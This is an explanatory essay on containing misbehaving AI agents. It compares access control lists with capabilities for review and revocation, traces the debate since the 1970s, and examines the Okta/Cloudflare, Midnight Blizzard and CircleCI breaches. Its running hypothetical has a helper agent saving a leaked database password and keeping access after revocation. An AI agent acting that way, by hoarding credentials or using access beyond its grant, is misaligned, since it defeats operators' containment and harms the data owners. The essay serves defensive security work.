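# Does revoking access or reviewing it matter more for containing misbehaving agents?

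## What it means to review access and to revoke it

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which resources, such as files, databases, code repositories or another company's online service, and how they may use them. These programs now include AI agents, which are built on a language model and pursue a goal by calling tools, reading documents and handing parts of the job to other agents. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that much of the difficulty of governing agents arises because an agent chooses its steps as it works, so its operators often cannot tell beforehand which resources it will need.

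Containing a misbehaving agent means stopping further harm, which is a separate job from repairing the harm already done. To contain an agent, operators can review access, which means finding out who can reach a given resource or what a given agent can reach. They can also revoke access, which means withdrawing it so that later attempts to use it fail. How easy each is depends on how the system stores its permissions.

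### Two ways to store the same permissions

An access control list (ACL) is attached to a resource and names who may use it and how. In a shared document, the ACL is the panel of names marked "can view" or "can edit". A capability is an unforgeable reference or token that names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines it as a kind of ticket. A system presented with a valid capability doesn't need to check a list of permitted users.

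Lampson's *Protection* (1971) put both arrangements into one table, the access matrix. It has a row for every party that can act and a column for every resource. Each cell lists the kinds of access that the row's party has to the column's resource, such as "read" or "write".

A small example will do for everything that follows. The owner of a code repository lets a coordinating agent read it. The coordinator splits up its job and gives one part to a helper agent. Somewhere in the repository a programmer once left the password of a reporting account, which can read a customer database. Before the coordinator delegates anything, the matrix looks like this:

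| | Repository | Customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | owner, read, write | |
| Coordinator | read | |
| Helper | | |
| Reporting account | | read |

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so storing the whole table makes little sense. A system can instead store each column with its resource, as an access control list, or each row with its party, as a set of capabilities.

Whether a system uses lists or capabilities determines which questions about access are quick to answer. With lists, a reviewer can find out who may use the repository in one lookup, which returns the owner and the coordinator. Finding out what the coordinator may use requires searching every resource's list, and a company with 10,000 resources has 10,000 lists. Capabilities make the second question quick and the first slow, provided that the reviewer can inspect what each agent holds.

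An investigator who has just caught an agent misbehaving usually needs a list of everything that agent can access. An ACL lists who can access one resource, so the common claim that ACLs make review easier holds only for reviews that start from a resource. An operator can build an index of all the ACLs to look up access by agent, but it will cover only the resources that someone has connected to it. Lampson considered a single global table of this sort and judged it usually impractical.

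Lists have a second weakness where agents are concerned. They need stable names for the parties on them. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, observe that ACL systems in practice name user accounts, because individual running programs appear and disappear too fast for anyone to keep the lists current. A helper agent may exist for a few minutes, and one account name may stand for dozens of helpers. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) favours capability tokens partly for this reason. (It also turns the matrix on its side, with lists as rows, which changes nothing of substance.)

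### Three meanings of "who has access"

Delegation means passing some or all of one's access to another agent or program. In Lampson's scheme, an entry in the matrix may carry a "copy flag", which lets the party holding it write the same entry into another party's row. Lampson wanted the flag so that a program could stop a faulty subordinate from giving access away. If the coordinator's "read" entry has the flag, the coordinator can copy it into the helper's row. The helper then appears in the repository's column, where any reviewer will find it.

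Delegation can also leave the matrix unchanged. The coordinator might read the files itself and send the text to the helper. Or it might give the helper a forwarder, a small program that sends the helper's requests to the repository using the coordinator's permission and returns the results. In both cases the repository's list still contains two names, and the helper's is not one of them.

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes permission from authority. A permission is a direct right, the kind the matrix records. Authority covers every effect a party can bring about, directly or through others. In their example, Alice may read a system file and Bob may not, but if Alice keeps sending Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. The helper is in Bob's position, so a reviewer who correctly lists everyone with permission to read the repository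 will miss it. This can happen without anyone misbehaving. Miller and Shapiro point out that a party that follows good practice by restricting what it passes on also hides the recipient from that kind of review.

The reviewer can fall back on an overestimate of who can reach the repository. To make one, the reviewer draws an arrow for every permission, including each agent's permission to message another agent, and marks every party that a chain of arrows connects to the repository. Unmarked parties cannot reach it through the system's own channels, while marked parties might, depending on what the agents in between pass on. If all the agents in a team can message one another and one of them can read the repository, the reviewer has to mark the whole team.

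Reviewers need an activity log to see who used the access, because it records actions, while the list and the overestimate cover only rights. Here, though, the forwarder sends the helper's requests using the coordinator's permission, so the repository's log attributes the helper's reads to the coordinator. Tracing them to the helper requires a separate log kept by the forwarder.

People use "who has access" to mean who is on the list, who can get access through someone else, or who has actually used it. In the example, the owner and the coordinator are on the list, the helper can also get access through the coordinator, and the helper may be the only one who has used it, under the coordinator's name.

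### What cutting off the coordinator removes

Suppose the helper starts behaving strangely and the owner deletes the coordinator's entry from the repository's list. If the helper works through a forwarder, its next request fails, because all its requests depend on the deleted entry.

Miller and colleagues describe a more selective way to revoke access. The helper reaches the repository through a forwarder, and the coordinator keeps a switch for that forwarder. When the coordinator throws the switch, the forwarder drops its link to the repository and the helper's reference stops working, but the coordinator keeps its own access. If the helper had passed its reference to a second helper, the second helper loses access too, and the coordinator doesn't need to know that the second helper exists. This is cascading revocation, in which withdrawing access also removes any access that was passed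 on from it.

Open delegation is harder to revoke. If the coordinator had written "read" into the helper's row, deleting the coordinator's entry would leave the helper's entry in place. A system can correct for this by keeping a delegation graph, a diagram of which party passed authority to which, but a bare list contains no such history. A review of the list would therefore find the delegation that survives revocation but miss the kind that ends when the coordinator's entry is deleted. Security researchers have debated this tradeoff since the 1970s.

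### Why the copied password survives

Before anyone cut anything, the helper read a configuration file, found the password of the reporting account and saved a copy.

The repository's access list doesn't show that the helper has a copy of the database password. That list covers only the repository, and the database's own list contains only the reporting account. When the owner revokes the helper's access to the repository, the helper still has the copy. It can't open the configuration file again, but it doesn't need to. The password still works, so the helper can connect to the database, and the log records the connection under the reporting account.

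A distinction in Miller and Shapiro's model explains the failure. Permission limits who can act on a file or program, but only knowledge limits who has a piece of data. An agent has any string it can remember or work out, whether that is the number 3 or somebody's private key. This does no harm in a pure capability system, because knowing a string gives no access to anything. A password removes that protection, because the database lets in anyone who knows the string.

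Human collaborators present the same problem in a milder form. According to GitHub's *Managing an individual's access to an organization repository*, when an organisation removes a person from a private repository, the person loses read and write access, and GitHub deletes any fork (a copy on GitHub's servers) they made. Local clones stay on the person's machine, and the organisation must make sure that the person deletes anything confidential. An employer can at least ask a former colleague to do this, but an agent's copy may be in its working notes or in a message to another agent, and somebody has to search for it.

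Credential rotation, which means replacing a key, password or token and making the old one invalid, disables every copy of the password at once, wherever the copies are. But somebody first has to know that the password was in the repository and which database it opened, and only a review can establish that. Rotation also doesn't remove customer records that the helper has already downloaded.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, address the related problem of credentials that an agent obtains during a task, such as the administrator's key that comes with a cloud server it orders. They argue that every check on the order can pass without anyone having decided whether the agent may use the key. Their design puts each new credential into a vault and gives the agent only a handle, which the agent cannot export. A broker rechecks the handle at every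 use, so a later revocation would still take effect. In their tests, the design rejected all 40 unsafe sequences of actions and accepted all 20 harmless ones.

Those sequences came from the researchers' own test set, and the guarantees assume that every acquisition passes through the broker. A plain-text password reaches the helper through an ordinary file read, so the vault would help only if something identified the password before the helper saw it.

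### OAuth mixes the two arrangements

Commercial systems seldom use either arrangement alone. Lampson described a hybrid in 1971. When a program opens a file, many systems check the access list once and give the program a capability, which the program uses for all later reads.

OAuth, the standard behind most screens that ask a user to let an application into an account, works in much the same way. The user's or administrator's permission is an OAuth grant. A server, here the issuer, gives the application tokens based on that grant. An access token lets the application access the account's data, usually for a limited time, and a refresh token lets it get new access tokens when old ones expire.

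These tokens work much like capabilities. Most are bearer tokens, credentials that work for whoever presents them. *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, includes a sample request whose token line contains only the word "Bearer" and a string of letters and digits, with no sender's name. Anyone with a copy of the string can use it, whether a thief or a helper that received it from the coordinator. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for delegation among agents, warns that passing on a whole signed token often grants too much access. In its example, agents that need only project data also inherit rights over personnel data.

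The issuer has something closer to a list. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes a token as a string that represents a grant. Under this standard, revoking one token can also invalidate the grant and other tokens from it. Connect2id's commercial OAuth server also deletes any stored record of the authorisation, according to its documentation, *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint*. An administrator can thus review the grants as if they were an ACL, then revoke one along with its tokens, as if it were a capability.

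Revoking access does not always end it immediately. Under the IETF draft, a server ordered to cut off a user must revoke all the user's active refresh tokens, but the draft only recommends that it invalidate the access tokens, so an access token already issued may keep working for a while.

How much the issuer knows depends on how the agents delegate. *CAPMAS* compares two ways of narrowing a token before handing it on:

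- In token exchange, the coordinator asks the issuer for a weaker token. This costs a network request at every handover, and it gives the issuer the chance to record each one.
- With chained capability tokens, the coordinator does the narrowing itself. The issuer starts the chain by computing *sig₀* = HMAC(*secret*, *identifier*), where HMAC is a checksum that only someone with the key can produce and the issuer alone has the secret. Each agent that delegates adds a restriction and uses the previous checksum as the key for the next, so later holders can add restrictions but cannot strip them off.

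The second way is faster, and it leaves the issuer with no record that the helper exists.

Real incidents therefore don't cleanly test access lists against capabilities. A company that shuts off a compromised application may look up its grants, revoke its tokens, rotate the passwords it could have seen and read the logs, all in one operation, so nobody can credit the outcome to either model. An incident can show which step was late or missing.

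### Two limits

Reviewing access does not by itself change what an agent can do. The helper can still reach the repository, and the password in it, after the owner discovers this. Review helps contain the helper only by showing the owner what access to revoke. In the example it helps a good deal, since without it nobody would think to rotate the reporting account's password.

Revoking access limits only what an agent can do afterwards. According to Zhou and Zhang, its effect depends on how far an operation has progressed. If the agent has not yet read the data, revocation prevents the read. If it has already stored the data, the operator needs separate controls on how the agent uses and releases the data. Once the agent has submitted a request, such as a purchase, cancelling its credential does not cancel the request, and the operator needs help from the service carrying it out. Information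 that has reached an outside recipient cannot be recalled.

How much either limit matters in practice depends on how often operators failed because they did not know which access to revoke, and how often the harm was complete before they revoked it.

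## The dispute over access lists and capabilities since the 1970s

In 1975 access lists looked better than capabilities for both review and revocation. Saltzer and Schroeder imagined that Doe gives Smith a capability for a segment (a block of stored data), then realises that the segment contains something confidential. Smith has already saved a copy of the capability somewhere unknown to Doe. Doe can only stop Smith from using it by destroying the segment, which also cuts off everyone Doe still trusts.

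Reviewing access was just as hard. To list everyone who could reach the segment, Doe would have to search every segment in the system for copies of the capability, then work out who could get to each copy. Smith might have given copies to people Doe had never heard of.

With an access list, Doe can revoke Smith's access to a segment by deleting Smith's name, and every later attempt by Smith fails. Doe can also read the list to see who may use the segment, but Saltzer and Schroeder say only that the list "apparently" shows this, because whoever controls the list can change it. In some of the systems they described, a department administrator can edit every list in the department, and so can add their own name at any time. A reviewer who wants to know who could gain access therefore also has to check who can edit the list, and read the membership lists for any names that stand for groups.

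Revocation by list also had a problem. Searching a list at every memory reference would be slow, so Saltzer and Schroeder suggested that the processor search it once and keep a hidden capability for later references. Deleting Smith's name from the list then does not affect hidden capabilities that running processors have already loaded, unless the system clears them all.

Designers had tried to control capabilities by restricting them. Some systems let programs store capabilities only in designated segments, which shortened the search for them. CTSS, an early time-sharing system at MIT, let a capability pass along a chain of at most two steps. These restrictions took away some of the freedom that made capabilities useful. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to keep freely copyable capabilities in the lowest layer of the system, under an access list that people could read and change.

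### Redell's links

Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, had already taken up Doe's problem. He wanted every holder of a capability to be able to pass it on and later withdraw it. In his scheme, the giver stores a capability for the resource in a small intermediate object, a link, and hands out an indirect capability that works only through that link. If the giver destroys the link, the recipient loses access, and so does everyone to whom the recipient passed the indirect capability. The forwarder with a switch described earlier descends from this scheme.

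His reasons for rejecting the alternatives are still useful. An owner could search a recipient's memory and delete the capabilities there, but a recipient that is still running can move them during the search, and copies may already be elsewhere. An owner could also change the resource's internal identifier, but this would disable every outstanding capability, including those of trusted users.

Redell also showed where a simple list of users fails. Suppose two coordinating agents each give the same helper read access to the repository, and the owner later stops trusting one of the coordinators. The helper should lose the access that came from that coordinator and keep the access from the other. Two links can express this difference, but a list with a single entry for the helper cannot.

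Links also allow partial withdrawal. Anyone who passes a capability on can add a link, and the final holder gets only the rights that every link permits, so a coordinator can reduce "read and write" to "read" without revoking all access. This design created many tiny segments, and the system had to follow the chain at every use. A badly made chain could form a loop. Redell concluded that revocation belonged in the base of the operating system, where designers could make it faster and harder to misuse.

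Doe could not learn from any of this who had the capability. Saltzer and Schroeder thought Redell's intermediate objects helped only slightly with auditing. Someone can cut a link without learning whose access they have revoked.

### Gligor's graph of copies

Gligor (1979), in *Review and revocation of access privileges distributed through capabilities*, proposed one remedy for both problems. The operating system records each copy of a capability in a capability propagation graph, a form of delegation graph. It stores the graph in memory associated with the programs that make the copies, but those programs cannot access it. Other operating-system processes update the graph in parallel as the system runs. Gligor claimed that this solved review and revocation "in their most general form".

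The earlier work suggests what such a large claim would have to cover. A general review should list every current holder, including those the owner never dealt with, and show how each got the capability. A general revocation should reach copies of copies. It should also be able to target one recipient, leave intact any access that recipient got by another route, and remove some rights but not others.

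The two coordinators show how a graph could meet these demands. The owner gives a capability for the repository to coordinator A and another to coordinator B. Both coordinators pass copies to the helper, and the helper passes the copy it got from A to a second helper:

- owner → A → helper → second helper
- owner → B → helper

A reviewer who follows the arrows forward from the owner finds all four agents. Following them backward from the second helper shows how it got access, which an ordinary access list does not record. If the owner then revokes what A received, the system can follow that branch and disable A's copy, the helper's copy from A and the second helper's copy. The helper's copy from B still works. This requires the graph to track individual copies, because a graph of holders alone would not show which of the helper's two copies went to the second helper.

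A capability system with a full propagation graph supports review better than a bare access list does, but the operating system must record every copy of a capability to maintain that graph. Programs copy capabilities constantly, and Saltzer and Schroeder counted it as a strength that one procedure could pass them to another as ordinary arguments. Gligor framed the problem around capabilities used for long-term distribution of access, a narrower task than tracking every temporary transfer between procedures.

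A propagation graph must also record deletions. If a program overwrites its copy of a capability and the graph still contains that copy, a review will list a holder who no longer has access. Redell had considered a much simpler record, a count of the capabilities that exist for each object, but rejected it partly because the system would have to detect every destroyed copy. A propagation graph also requires the system to do this, and it needs space to record each copy and its origin.

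Updating the graph in parallel spares programs from waiting. But if the helper copies its capability just before the owner revokes it, the new copy could escape revocation unless the system delays either the copying or the revocation until the graph is up to date. The more strictly a system prevents this, the less it gains from updating in parallel.

Such a graph omits two kinds of spread. The first is copied information: if a coordinator reads files and sends the text to a helper, it has copied no capability, so the helper doesn't appear. The second is any copy of a capability that the operating system can't recognise. In some systems a capability is only a string of bits, which a program can put in any message without the operating system detecting it. OAuth's bearer tokens are like this.

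### Why evaluators wanted names

In the 1980s, review became a condition of sale for some systems. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book, graded computer systems by how much buyers could trust their security. At class B3, the second-highest grade, users had to be able to specify for each named object which individuals and groups could access it and how, and who could not access it at all.

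The National Computer Security Center, which carried out the evaluations, described discretionary access control as restricting access by the identity of users and groups. Plain capabilities fit this description badly because the guard in a capability system checks the capability, not who presents it. The guard therefore cannot keep out a particular person who has obtained a valid copy. Saltzer and Schroeder had already observed that this makes it hard to determine who is accountable for an access.

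Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert named this concern in the title of a 1984 paper, *An Augmented Capability Architecture to Support Lattice Security and Traceability of Access*, where traceability means being able to establish who can reach an object. Karger's 1988 thesis, *Improving security and performance for capability systems*, which Herbert supervised, devoted a chapter to the problem and proposed limiting capabilities with an access control list. A helper that receives a copy of a capability can then use it only if the helper is also on the resource's list. The reviewer can again use a list to see who has access, but the coordinator can no longer delegate without involving anyone else.

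Other designers have combined access lists with capabilities. In *Access control lists in password capability environments*, Lopriore attaches an access list to every object in a system with password-based capabilities to support both review and revocation.

Evaluators did consider capability systems. Gligor, Huskamp and colleagues analysed for the evaluation teams how far such systems could meet the criteria in *Traditional Capability-Based Systems* (1987), and Norman Hardy, who had described the architecture of the capability system KeyKOS, helped to review the drafts. But the burden of proof was on the capability designers. An evaluator could inspect an access list at once, even though, as the department administrator's case shows, the list could leave out people who were able to add themselves.

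### The "Irrevocability Myth"

The belief that capabilities could not be revoked was common by 2001, when Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote that with capabilities, delegation is trivial and "revocation is infeasible". Miller and colleagues quoted them in 2003 as an example of what they called the Irrevocability Myth.

In their rebuttal, Miller and colleagues concede that once Bob holds a capability, nobody else can remove it. But if Alice gave him a forwarder, she can switch it off, which revokes his access without revoking his capability. They credit the method to Redell and name later systems that used it, including KeyKOS and EROS. Both cached the result of following a chain of forwarders so that the extra step would not slow every access.

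They blamed the myth that capabilities cannot be revoked on a bad analogy, which treats a capability as a door key that Bob can copy for anyone and Alice cannot get back. If a capability is instead a reference to a program, Alice can put another program between Bob and the original, then revoke his access by having it stop passing on his requests. This works only if resources can act as programs that receive requests and pass them on, so the myth is true of systems where they can't.

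Miller and Shapiro also argued that, for thirty years, formal studies of access had looked only at the arrangement of permissions and had treated every program as hostile. That assumption is safe for most programs, but it overlooks those written to enforce a policy, such as Alice's forwarder. Anyone who ignores what the forwarder does will conclude that Bob can reach the resource through it forever.

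I find little left to dispute about revocation, provided that Alice used a forwarder from the start. If she gave Bob a direct capability, she has the same problem revoking it that Doe had in 1975. I find review less settled. "Capability Myths Demolished" argues against three myths, about equivalence, confinement and revocation, but the claim that a capability system makes it hard to list who has access is not among them.

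### The 2015 exchange

The argument came up again on the Cryptography mailing list in February 2015. Nico Williams wrote that people can audit access lists, whereas auditing capability tokens means examining the running state of entire systems, which he thought impractical. Arcieri (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, replied the same day that this "isn't true at all". He accused Williams of imagining a system with no confinement or revocation, and referred him to the 2003 paper.

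Arcieri's reply doesn't quite answer Williams, who had in effect restated Saltzer and Schroeder's point about searching every segment. Under confinement, a capability can travel only between programs already connected by some path, so a reviewer can rule out any program with no path to a holder. This narrows the search but doesn't produce a list of holders. Revocation lets an owner cut off holders without identifying them. If Williams meant that no capability system could do better, he was wrong, because Gligor had designed one that could do so 36 years earlier.

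Leichter (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, complained a few days later that the 2003 paper considered clever additions to capability systems but not similar additions to access lists. He also complained that its examples were chosen to suit capabilities, and offered one that didn't suit them, a file that only people working in Area 51 may open. An access list can store that condition and check it each time someone tries to open the file. A capability system has to find everyone who qualifies, give them capabilities, and revoke those capabilities as people leave. If it instead stores the condition and checks it at each request, it contains a hidden access list.

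A rule that only agents assigned to an open task may read the repository would raise the same difficulty. If the system checks the rule at every request, closing the task ends the whole team's access without anyone looking up its members.

Bill Frantz answered that the paper had used no extensions, because capability systems of the kind it described dated from the 1970s. Redell's thesis supports him only in part. Redell first tried to build links on a typical capability system without changing it, but a recipient could extract the capability stored in the link and escape revocation, so he had to modify the base system. An intermediary program would have worked without the change, but it was slow and forced the recipient to make a different kind of request. Frantz is right about the kind of system that the method of Miller and colleagues assumes, where programs reach everything by sending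 messages, which a forwarder can relay.

Peter Gutmann raised a different objection, that a writer can demolish any myth by choosing examples carefully and offering solutions that need not work in practice. KeyKOS and EROS are fair evidence against the charge that revocable capabilities existed only on paper, but they don't show that ordinary developers would remember to put a forwarder in front of every resource they share.

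Leichter's most useful point for an investigator is that a complete audit must be able to establish whether a given party had access to a given file at a given time. That requires a history of changes, which neither a current access list nor a current set of capabilities provides. Leichter had never seen an access list system that consulted such a history.

### Horton and the record of who delegated

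*Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, a 2007 paper by Miller, Jed Donnelley and Alan Karp, addresses the gap in accountability. It describes Horton, a protocol that lets programs in a capability system record who is responsible for each request and delegation.

In the running example, the coordinator wants the helper to read the repository. Under Horton, the coordinator asks the program that guards the repository to make a new reference for the helper, instead of handing over its own. The guard labels the new reference with the helper's identity and seals it so that only the helper can open it. The guard can also record that the coordinator made the introduction. When the helper later reads a file, the request arrives through the helper's own reference, so the log shows the helper's name. If the coordinator had used a shared forwarder, the log would show the coordinator's name instead.

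The guard now has most of what an access list provides. It can list the references it has issued, identify who requested each, and disable the helper's reference without affecting the coordinator's, all without a central administrator having to approve every new name.

This design loses the automatic cascade. The helper's reference does not run through the coordinator's, so cutting off the coordinator leaves the helper connected. To remove both, the guard has to follow its record of introductions and disable each reference that descends from the coordinator's. Somebody has to write the rule for this, and the guard will miss any reference it cannot trace because the record is incomplete.

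Each handover also requires an exchange with the guard, much as token exchange requires a request to the issuer, and the guard must keep an entry for every delegation. A coordinator can still avoid introducing the helper by relaying the helper's requests. The log then shows the coordinator as responsible, which is reasonable but doesn't help find the helper. Names also prove little if an agent can create new identities at will.

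### Which differences belong to the models

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Can a reviewer list the current holders? | Does it record who passed access on? | Does cutting off one party cut off those after it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare access list | Yes, once groups are expanded | No | No | Keeping names current |
| Direct capabilities | Only by searching the system | No | No | Little control after sharing |
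| Redell's links | No | Only link by link | Yes | A link for each gift, followed at each use |
| Gligor's graph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recording every copy and deletion |
| Horton | Yes, for introduced parties | Yes | Only if the guard follows its record | An exchange and an entry per delegation |

Much of the dispute has been about the contents of this table, most of which are matters of implementation. A list can store who added each name, and some databases use that history to revoke access recursively. A capability system can keep a graph. Either can delay revocation by caching an earlier decision. Even the use of coarse user accounts on most access lists is a habit. Miller and colleagues described that weakness as one found "in practice" and noted that Lampson's original scheme allowed separate entries for individual processes.

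The models themselves differ in what the guard checks at the moment of use. A guard with a list checks a name, so it can exclude a particular party, and the list shows who would be admitted. A guard that checks only a capability admits whoever presents it, and the guard's owner can learn the holders' names only from a separate record. But a holder can delegate access without asking anyone to edit a list. Designs that add names to capabilities, from Karger's to Horton, make access reviewable again, but holders can delegate less independently.

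Commercial services issue tokens as plain strings, which matters more than whether they use access lists or capabilities. Software can copy a string without the issuer's knowledge, so neither a propagation graph nor a protocol like Horton will record a thief's copy. Revoking the token disables every copy, as rotating a password does, but an operator can revoke only a token they know exists.

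## How Cloudflare missed four credentials after the Okta breach

In the autumn of 2023 Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, left four stolen credentials working for more than a month, although it had the means to disable them. Its staff eventually disabled one of them 35 minutes after the first alert.

The theft began at Okta, whose software handles logins for other companies. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that from 28 September to 17 October an intruder had access to files that 134 customers had sent to Okta's support desk. Some were recordings of browser traffic that contained session tokens, the bearer tokens that keep a user logged in.

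Okta had trouble working out which tokens to revoke. Its support system logged one kind of event when someone opened a file from a customer's case, and another kind when someone went straight to the list of files, as the intruder did. Investigators missed the downloads for 14 days, until a customer gave them an IP address to search for. On 17 October Okta disabled the account the intruder was using and revoked the session tokens in every file its logs showed the intruder had opened. A day later it found that the logs were missing the intruder's final hours of activity, and on 19 October it revoked the remaining tokens.

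*How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reports that the intruder took a session token from a Cloudflare employee's support ticket and used it on 18 October, a day after Okta's first round of revocations. The token was probably among those Okta missed in that round, though neither company confirms this. Cloudflare's staff noticed the attack themselves and believed they had contained it before the intruder gained lasting access.

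The intruder had taken thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all, but Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas admit in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that it missed one service token and three service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people. Three of the four gave access to Atlassian products: Jira (a bug database), Confluence (a wiki) and Bitbucket (which stores source code).

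| Missed credential | What it opened | Intruder's first successful use |
|---|---|---|
| Moveworks service token | Remote access to the Atlassian system | 15 November |
| Smartsheet service account | Administrator rights in Jira | 15 November |
| Bitbucket service account | Source code | 22 November |
| AWS service account | A separate cloud environment with no customer data | 14 November |

### What the intruder read, and how Cloudflare removed them

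The intruder waited almost four weeks before trying the credentials. On 14 November they failed to log in to Cloudflare's Okta system and its dashboard, but they got into the AWS environment. The next day they used the Moveworks token to get through Cloudflare's gateway and the Smartsheet account to enter Jira and Confluence.

The attackers searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and opened 202 of its 194,100 pages. They also opened 36 of roughly two million Jira tickets, including some about how Cloudflare replaced secrets and how it had responded to the Okta breach. Later they viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories and archived 76 of them on the Atlassian server. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether those archives had left the server, so it treated them as stolen.

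The intruder also tried to reach a server in an unopened data centre in São Paulo. The attempt failed, even though Cloudflare wasn't enforcing its access control list there. Anyone reviewing that list would have been misled about who could connect.

Cloudflare's security team learned of the intruder at 16:00 UTC on 23 November, when an automatic alert reported that the Smartsheet account had joined an administrators' group. By then the intruder had been reading with valid credentials for more than a week without the team noticing. The team disabled the account at 16:35, but a week earlier the intruder had used it to create an ordinary-looking Atlassian user as a backup. Staff found and disabled that user at 17:23. The intruder had also installed Sliver, a remote-control program, on the Atlassian server, and was last active at 10:44 the next morning. Cloudflare removed Sliver at 11:59.

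Disabling the Smartsheet account did not remove the new user or Sliver, so staff had to find each separately. In October they could have shut the intruder out of Jira by disabling that one account, but by late November they also had to search for whatever the intruder had added through it.

### Where the figure of 5,000 credentials belongs

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloudflare Hacked Following Okta Compromise* (2024), the security vendor Valence writes that Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials after the Okta breach and missed four. This order is wrong. According to Prince and colleagues, Cloudflare made those replacements during "Code Red", a company-wide effort that began on 27 November, after it had removed the intruder. The technology news site The Stack gives the correct order.

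Cloudflare's October rotation covered only the leaked credentials, and it missed four because it made a mistake in deciding which of those to replace. It replaced every production credential only afterwards, and the security firm CrowdStrike found no sign of the intruder after 24 November. The order matters because Valence's version, in which Cloudflare replaced everything and still missed four credentials, would count against wholesale rotation.

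### Would a list have been enough?

Prince and colleagues write that Cloudflare left the four credentials in place because it mistakenly believed they were unused, so someone seems to have known about them and decided they didn't matter. Even if they had been unused, that would have been a poor reason to keep them. A system accepts a valid credential whether or not its owner has used it lately, and revoking an unused one disrupts nothing.

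Cloudflare does not explain why anyone thought otherwise. Perhaps they saw rotation only as a way to give programs new passwords. If no program needed one, there would seem to be nothing to do, and nobody would delete the old password.

A list of every leaked credential, with the date Cloudflare disabled each one, would have caught the four it missed, because their dates would have been blank. Cloudflare would have had to compile the list from several systems, since the four credentials belonged to its gateway, Jira, Bitbucket and AWS. It would also have needed a rule that an entry stays open until someone has disabled the old credential, even if staff believe it is unused.

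Records of last use might have corrected Cloudflare's false belief that the credentials were unused. But under the reasoning Cloudflare followed in October, an empty record would have seemed a good reason to leave a credential in place. Such records can also be ambiguous or wrong. According to AWS's *AccessKeyLastUsed*, the field for the region where a key was last used reads "N/A" if nobody has used the key since tracking began in April 2015, but also if the user has no key. In May 2018, some of AWS's records of password use were wrong for about three weeks, and AWS advises customers who delete idle accounts to allow for this.

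Okta had a different problem. The stolen tokens were in the files the intruder had opened, and Okta could identify those files only from an activity log, not from a list of credentials.

### Microsoft's forgotten test application

Cloudflare at least knew in October that someone had stolen its credentials, whereas Microsoft had no such warning about an old test application that still had powerful access to its corporate systems.

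Microsoft (2024) disclosed in January that a Russian state group it calls Midnight Blizzard had begun breaking into its systems in late November 2023. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January. The group had guessed the password of an old account that required no second login step. The account was in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud. The group then took emails from senior leaders and from security and legal staff.

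Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains how the attackers got from a test account to executives' email. They used the account to find and take over an old OAuth application with elevated access to the corporate environment. They then created new OAuth applications and a new user to approve them, and used the old application to grant the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes. Resetting the test account's password would not have withdrawn those grants.

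A list of who could read Microsoft's email might not have revealed the danger beforehand. Microsoft doesn't say whether the old application could read email itself, but the application could give others that access, as Saltzer and Schroeder's department administrator could.

Microsoft now advises customers to look more closely at the privileges of identities no longer in use. Cloudflare did the opposite in October, leaving credentials alone because they appeared unused.

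Routine cleaning is hard to do by reading lists because there are so many forgotten applications. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) reported that the company had eliminated 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) puts the number of eliminated applications at 1.4 million, presumably including the earlier ones. Records of last use are more valuable for this work than they would have been to Cloudflare in October, because reviewers have no set of leaked credentials to work through and need some other way to choose where to start.

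By March 2024, Microsoft had found that the group was using information from the stolen emails to enter some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft also had a second inventory to make, because some of the emails contained secrets that customers had shared with it. It had to search the stolen messages for these secrets and contact the customers.

### What it costs to replace everything

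If Cloudflare had skipped the review and revoked every credential in October, the intruder could not have used any of the four in November. Rotating every credential removes the need to judge which ones are in use, a judgement Cloudflare got wrong.

Revoking credentials can work even when nobody knows they were stolen. In 2023 a China-based group used a stolen Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge login tokens and read email at 22 organisations. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024) found that Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key. Reviewing the tokens Microsoft had issued would not have helped, because the group made its own. Routinely replacing old keys would have made the stolen one useless.

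Microsoft had stopped replacing those keys in 2021, after a major outage linked to the manual process. It also had no automatic alert for the age of active keys. Even a simple rule like "replace every old key" requires a record of every key and its creation date.

How much of an inventory an operator needs depends partly on who issued the credentials. CircleCI, which builds and tests software for other companies, found out in the winter of 2022–23 that an intruder had copied its customers' secrets. CircleCI says it revoked all personal tokens created for its own service before 5 January 2023. An issuer can revoke tokens this way without knowing who holds copies.

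Replacing tokens for other services was slower. The intruder had taken the data on 22 December. CircleCI began replacing all its customers' GitHub tokens on 31 December and finished on 7 January, even though it had worked with GitHub to raise the limit on requests. It also asked customers to replace the other secrets they had stored with it, such as keys to their own cloud systems. It wrote a script that listed the secrets to replace. For some secrets, it also added a date field so that customers could check whether they had replaced them.

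One of those customers was a hosting platform at Britain's Ministry of Justice. The ministry's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) lists a repair time of 673 hours, about four weeks. Staff found that teams had shared service accounts between areas of the platform, which exposed more secrets than expected, so they decided to replace everything. They worked in phases, starting with the accounts most closely tied to CircleCI, and had to publish instructions for users to replace their own secrets. The last phase dealt with keys that the platform's code did not manage, which staff could not have found by reading that code.

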